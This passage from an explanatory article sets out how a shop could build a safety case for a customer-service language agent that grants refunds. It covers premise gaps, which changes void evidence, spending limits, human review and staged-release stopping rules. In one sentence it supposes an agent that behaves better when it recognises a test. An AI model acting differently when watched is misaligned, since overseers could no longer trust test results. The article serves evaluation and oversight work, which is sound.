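5. The remaining surprises are rare, and monitoring will catch them before they do serious harm.
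6. The system and the world stay close to what the developer tested.

The argument needs all six premises to hold, so it can be no stronger than the weakest one. If the shop were 90% sure of each premise and the doubts were independent, the chance that all six hold would be 53%. Depending on how much the doubts overlap, that chance could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

The shop can find some evidence for every premise, but each has a gap:

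| Premise | Evidence the shop can collect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | Software that enforces tools, amounts and dates | A reliable check on what a message means |
| Representative scenarios | A random sample of real conversations, sorted by type | Customers who gave up before writing, and future fraudsters |
| Valid simulator | Comparisons with real customers for common requests | Comparisons for rare requests |
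| Passed tests | Repeated runs and checks of the database | A reliable judge of promises and advice |
| Rare surprises that monitoring catches | An estimate of unseen types, and a log of every tool call | A way to notice harm that nobody reports |
| Stability | Records of each version, and monthly comparisons of traffic | Control over rented models and over what customers do |

For an agent already in use, the premise about the simulator fails first. The shop can define the domain fairly well and draw its scenarios from real conversations, but simulated customers don't predict failure rates accurately enough. At Nubank, the simulated failure rate for one version was 11.9 percentage points too high. Nubank measured general quality, not wrong refunds, but even an error a tenth as large would make the simulated rate useless to a shop that wants to show a wrong-refund rate below 0.1%.

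A new agent fails one step earlier, because the shop has no conversations with it from which to draw representative scenarios.

Replaying real messages avoids part of the simulator problem for claims about single replies, but showing that the agent resolves whole cases correctly still requires a simulated customer or a live trial. If the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the premise that it passes the tests also becomes doubtful.

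The premise about surprises is weakest for fraud, because a fraudster could use a new trick many times in one night. Monitoring might find the trick by morning, but whether it has done serious harm by then depends on how much money the agent can pay out overnight.

### Which changes void earlier evidence

Even a sound argument applies only to the version that the shop tested. Some changes undermine more of the evidence than others:

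| Change | Evidence that no longer counts | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Test results, failure-rate bounds, and comparisons between simulated and real customers | The list of situations and their frequencies; tests of limits enforced by software |
| New instructions (prompt) | The same, until tests show how far the behaviour has changed | The same |
| New tool | The domain definition, the list of situations, and results wherever the agent could now use the tool | Tests of software limits on the other tools |
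| New returns policy | Pass rules and results for the affected requests, and possibly the recent mix of requests | Tests of unchanged software limits |

A new model invalidates the most test results, but a new tool undermines an earlier step in the argument, because the shop's list of situations no longer fits the domain.

A new sentence in the agent's instructions can affect behavior it doesn't mention. A language agent, like a simulated customer, has no separate setting for each behavior, so a sentence about politeness could also make it more likely to grant refunds. A new returns policy causes the same problem if the agent reads it as part of its instructions.

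Some driving systems now share this difficulty. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has proposed examining whether the UN rules need special requirements for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. Japan is concerned, among other things, that engineers can't easily see how such a model makes decisions or trace the cause of an accident. The working group also plans to discuss updates and the thresholds for them. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its AI development, including its data, testing and control of changes, so that each model update wouldn't need a new approval. That would save work, but Waymo's school-bus fault arrived in a routine software release, so a process audit would still need to be backed by tests of the updated system.

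The shop can limit the work by comparing versions directly. It could replay 10,000 recent messages once with the new version and twice with the old one. The old version needs a second run because an agent's behavior varies even when nothing has changed.

Suppose that, across 10,000 messages, the old version's tool calls differ between two runs for 4% of messages, and the new version's differ from the old version's for 9%. The new instructions have then clearly changed the agent's behaviour, and an employee can read the 900 different replies in about 15 hours at one minute each. If the two figures are about the same, the earlier evidence is probably still useful for common requests, but it is not enough for rare failures. By the 3/n rule, finding no new wrong refunds in 10,000 replies only shows that the new version causes them in fewer than about 0.03% of replies.

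A rented model can also change without the shop knowing. Running the same 200 tests every night would reveal a large change, but not a subtle one. The shop should also ask its supplier for a fixed version and for notice before retiring it.

### What can replace missing evidence

When a premise fails, the shop can collect more evidence or reduce what the agent can do. Reducing its authority is often quicker, and some limits work even in situations nobody has thought of.

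**Narrower permissions** reduce what the test suite has to cover. If the shop stops the agent from changing addresses, the agent can no longer send a parcel to the wrong place. The shop then has to test only whether the agent passes address-change requests to a person. If 1% of a million monthly conversations concern address changes and each handover costs €4, the restriction costs €40,000 a month.

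**Spending limits** cap the loss without any estimate of how often the agent fails. Suppose a new version handles 1% of conversations, or about 333 a day, and a quarter of them are refund requests averaging €40. The version would normally pay out at most about €3,300 a day, so the shop could set a daily limit of €5,000. Over nine days, the shop could lose at most €45,000, even if every refund were wrong. The shop can also delay payments until the next morning, so it can cancel them if the same story appears in 200 conversations overnight.

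Human approval can replace evidence that the agent judges difficult cases correctly. At €4 each, having a person review all of the roughly 8,300 daily refund requests would cost about €33,000 a day, and reviewing only the riskiest tenth about €3,300. The reviewer needs to see the order, the photo and the customer's own words, because someone who sees only the agent's summary will probably repeat its mistake. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. For example, a Waymo assistant wrongly reported that a school bus had no active signals.

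**Staged release** replaces the simulated customer with real customers while few of them are at risk. An employee could read all 333 daily conversations with the new version in about five and a half hours. After nine days, the shop would have reviewed about 3,000 conversations.

**A threshold for stopping** makes the release depend on a rule instead of on how keen the team is to continue. If the shop tolerates wrong refunds in 0.1% of conversations, it should expect three in 3,000. It could decide beforehand to stop as soon as it finds seven:

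| True rate of wrong refunds | Expected in 3,000 conversations | Chance that the shop stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3% |
| 0.2% | 6 | 39% |
| 0.5% | 15 | 99% |

The rule almost always catches a version that makes wrong refunds at five times the rate the shop tolerates, but it misses most versions that make them at twice that rate. Reviewing 30,000 conversations in the next stage, with a suitable threshold, would catch nearly all of those too, and would take about 500 hours. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong refund. If they notice only half, a version with a true rate of 0.2% will look acceptable.

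None of these limits fully controls what the agent writes. The shop can reduce the risk of wrong advice by having ordinary software insert deadlines and amounts from its records, but it still needs tests and reviews for everything else the agent tells customers.

### Official guidance for language agents

Official guidance on AI already includes parts of this argument. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, has a chapter saying that developers of the most capable models should justify in writing why a model's large-scale risks are acceptable and state the conditions that would invalidate that justification. This resembles a safety case with stated assumptions, but it applies to the model's developer, not to a shop that uses the model to answer customers.

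Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is closer to the shop's situation. It recommends testing agents, limiting their autonomy and their access to tools and data, and requiring human approval at important points. The framework is voluntary too, and doesn't require a company to show what share of real use its tests represent. A shop that followed it would have many of the substitutes for coverage evidence, but would still have to decide for itself how much evidence was enough.
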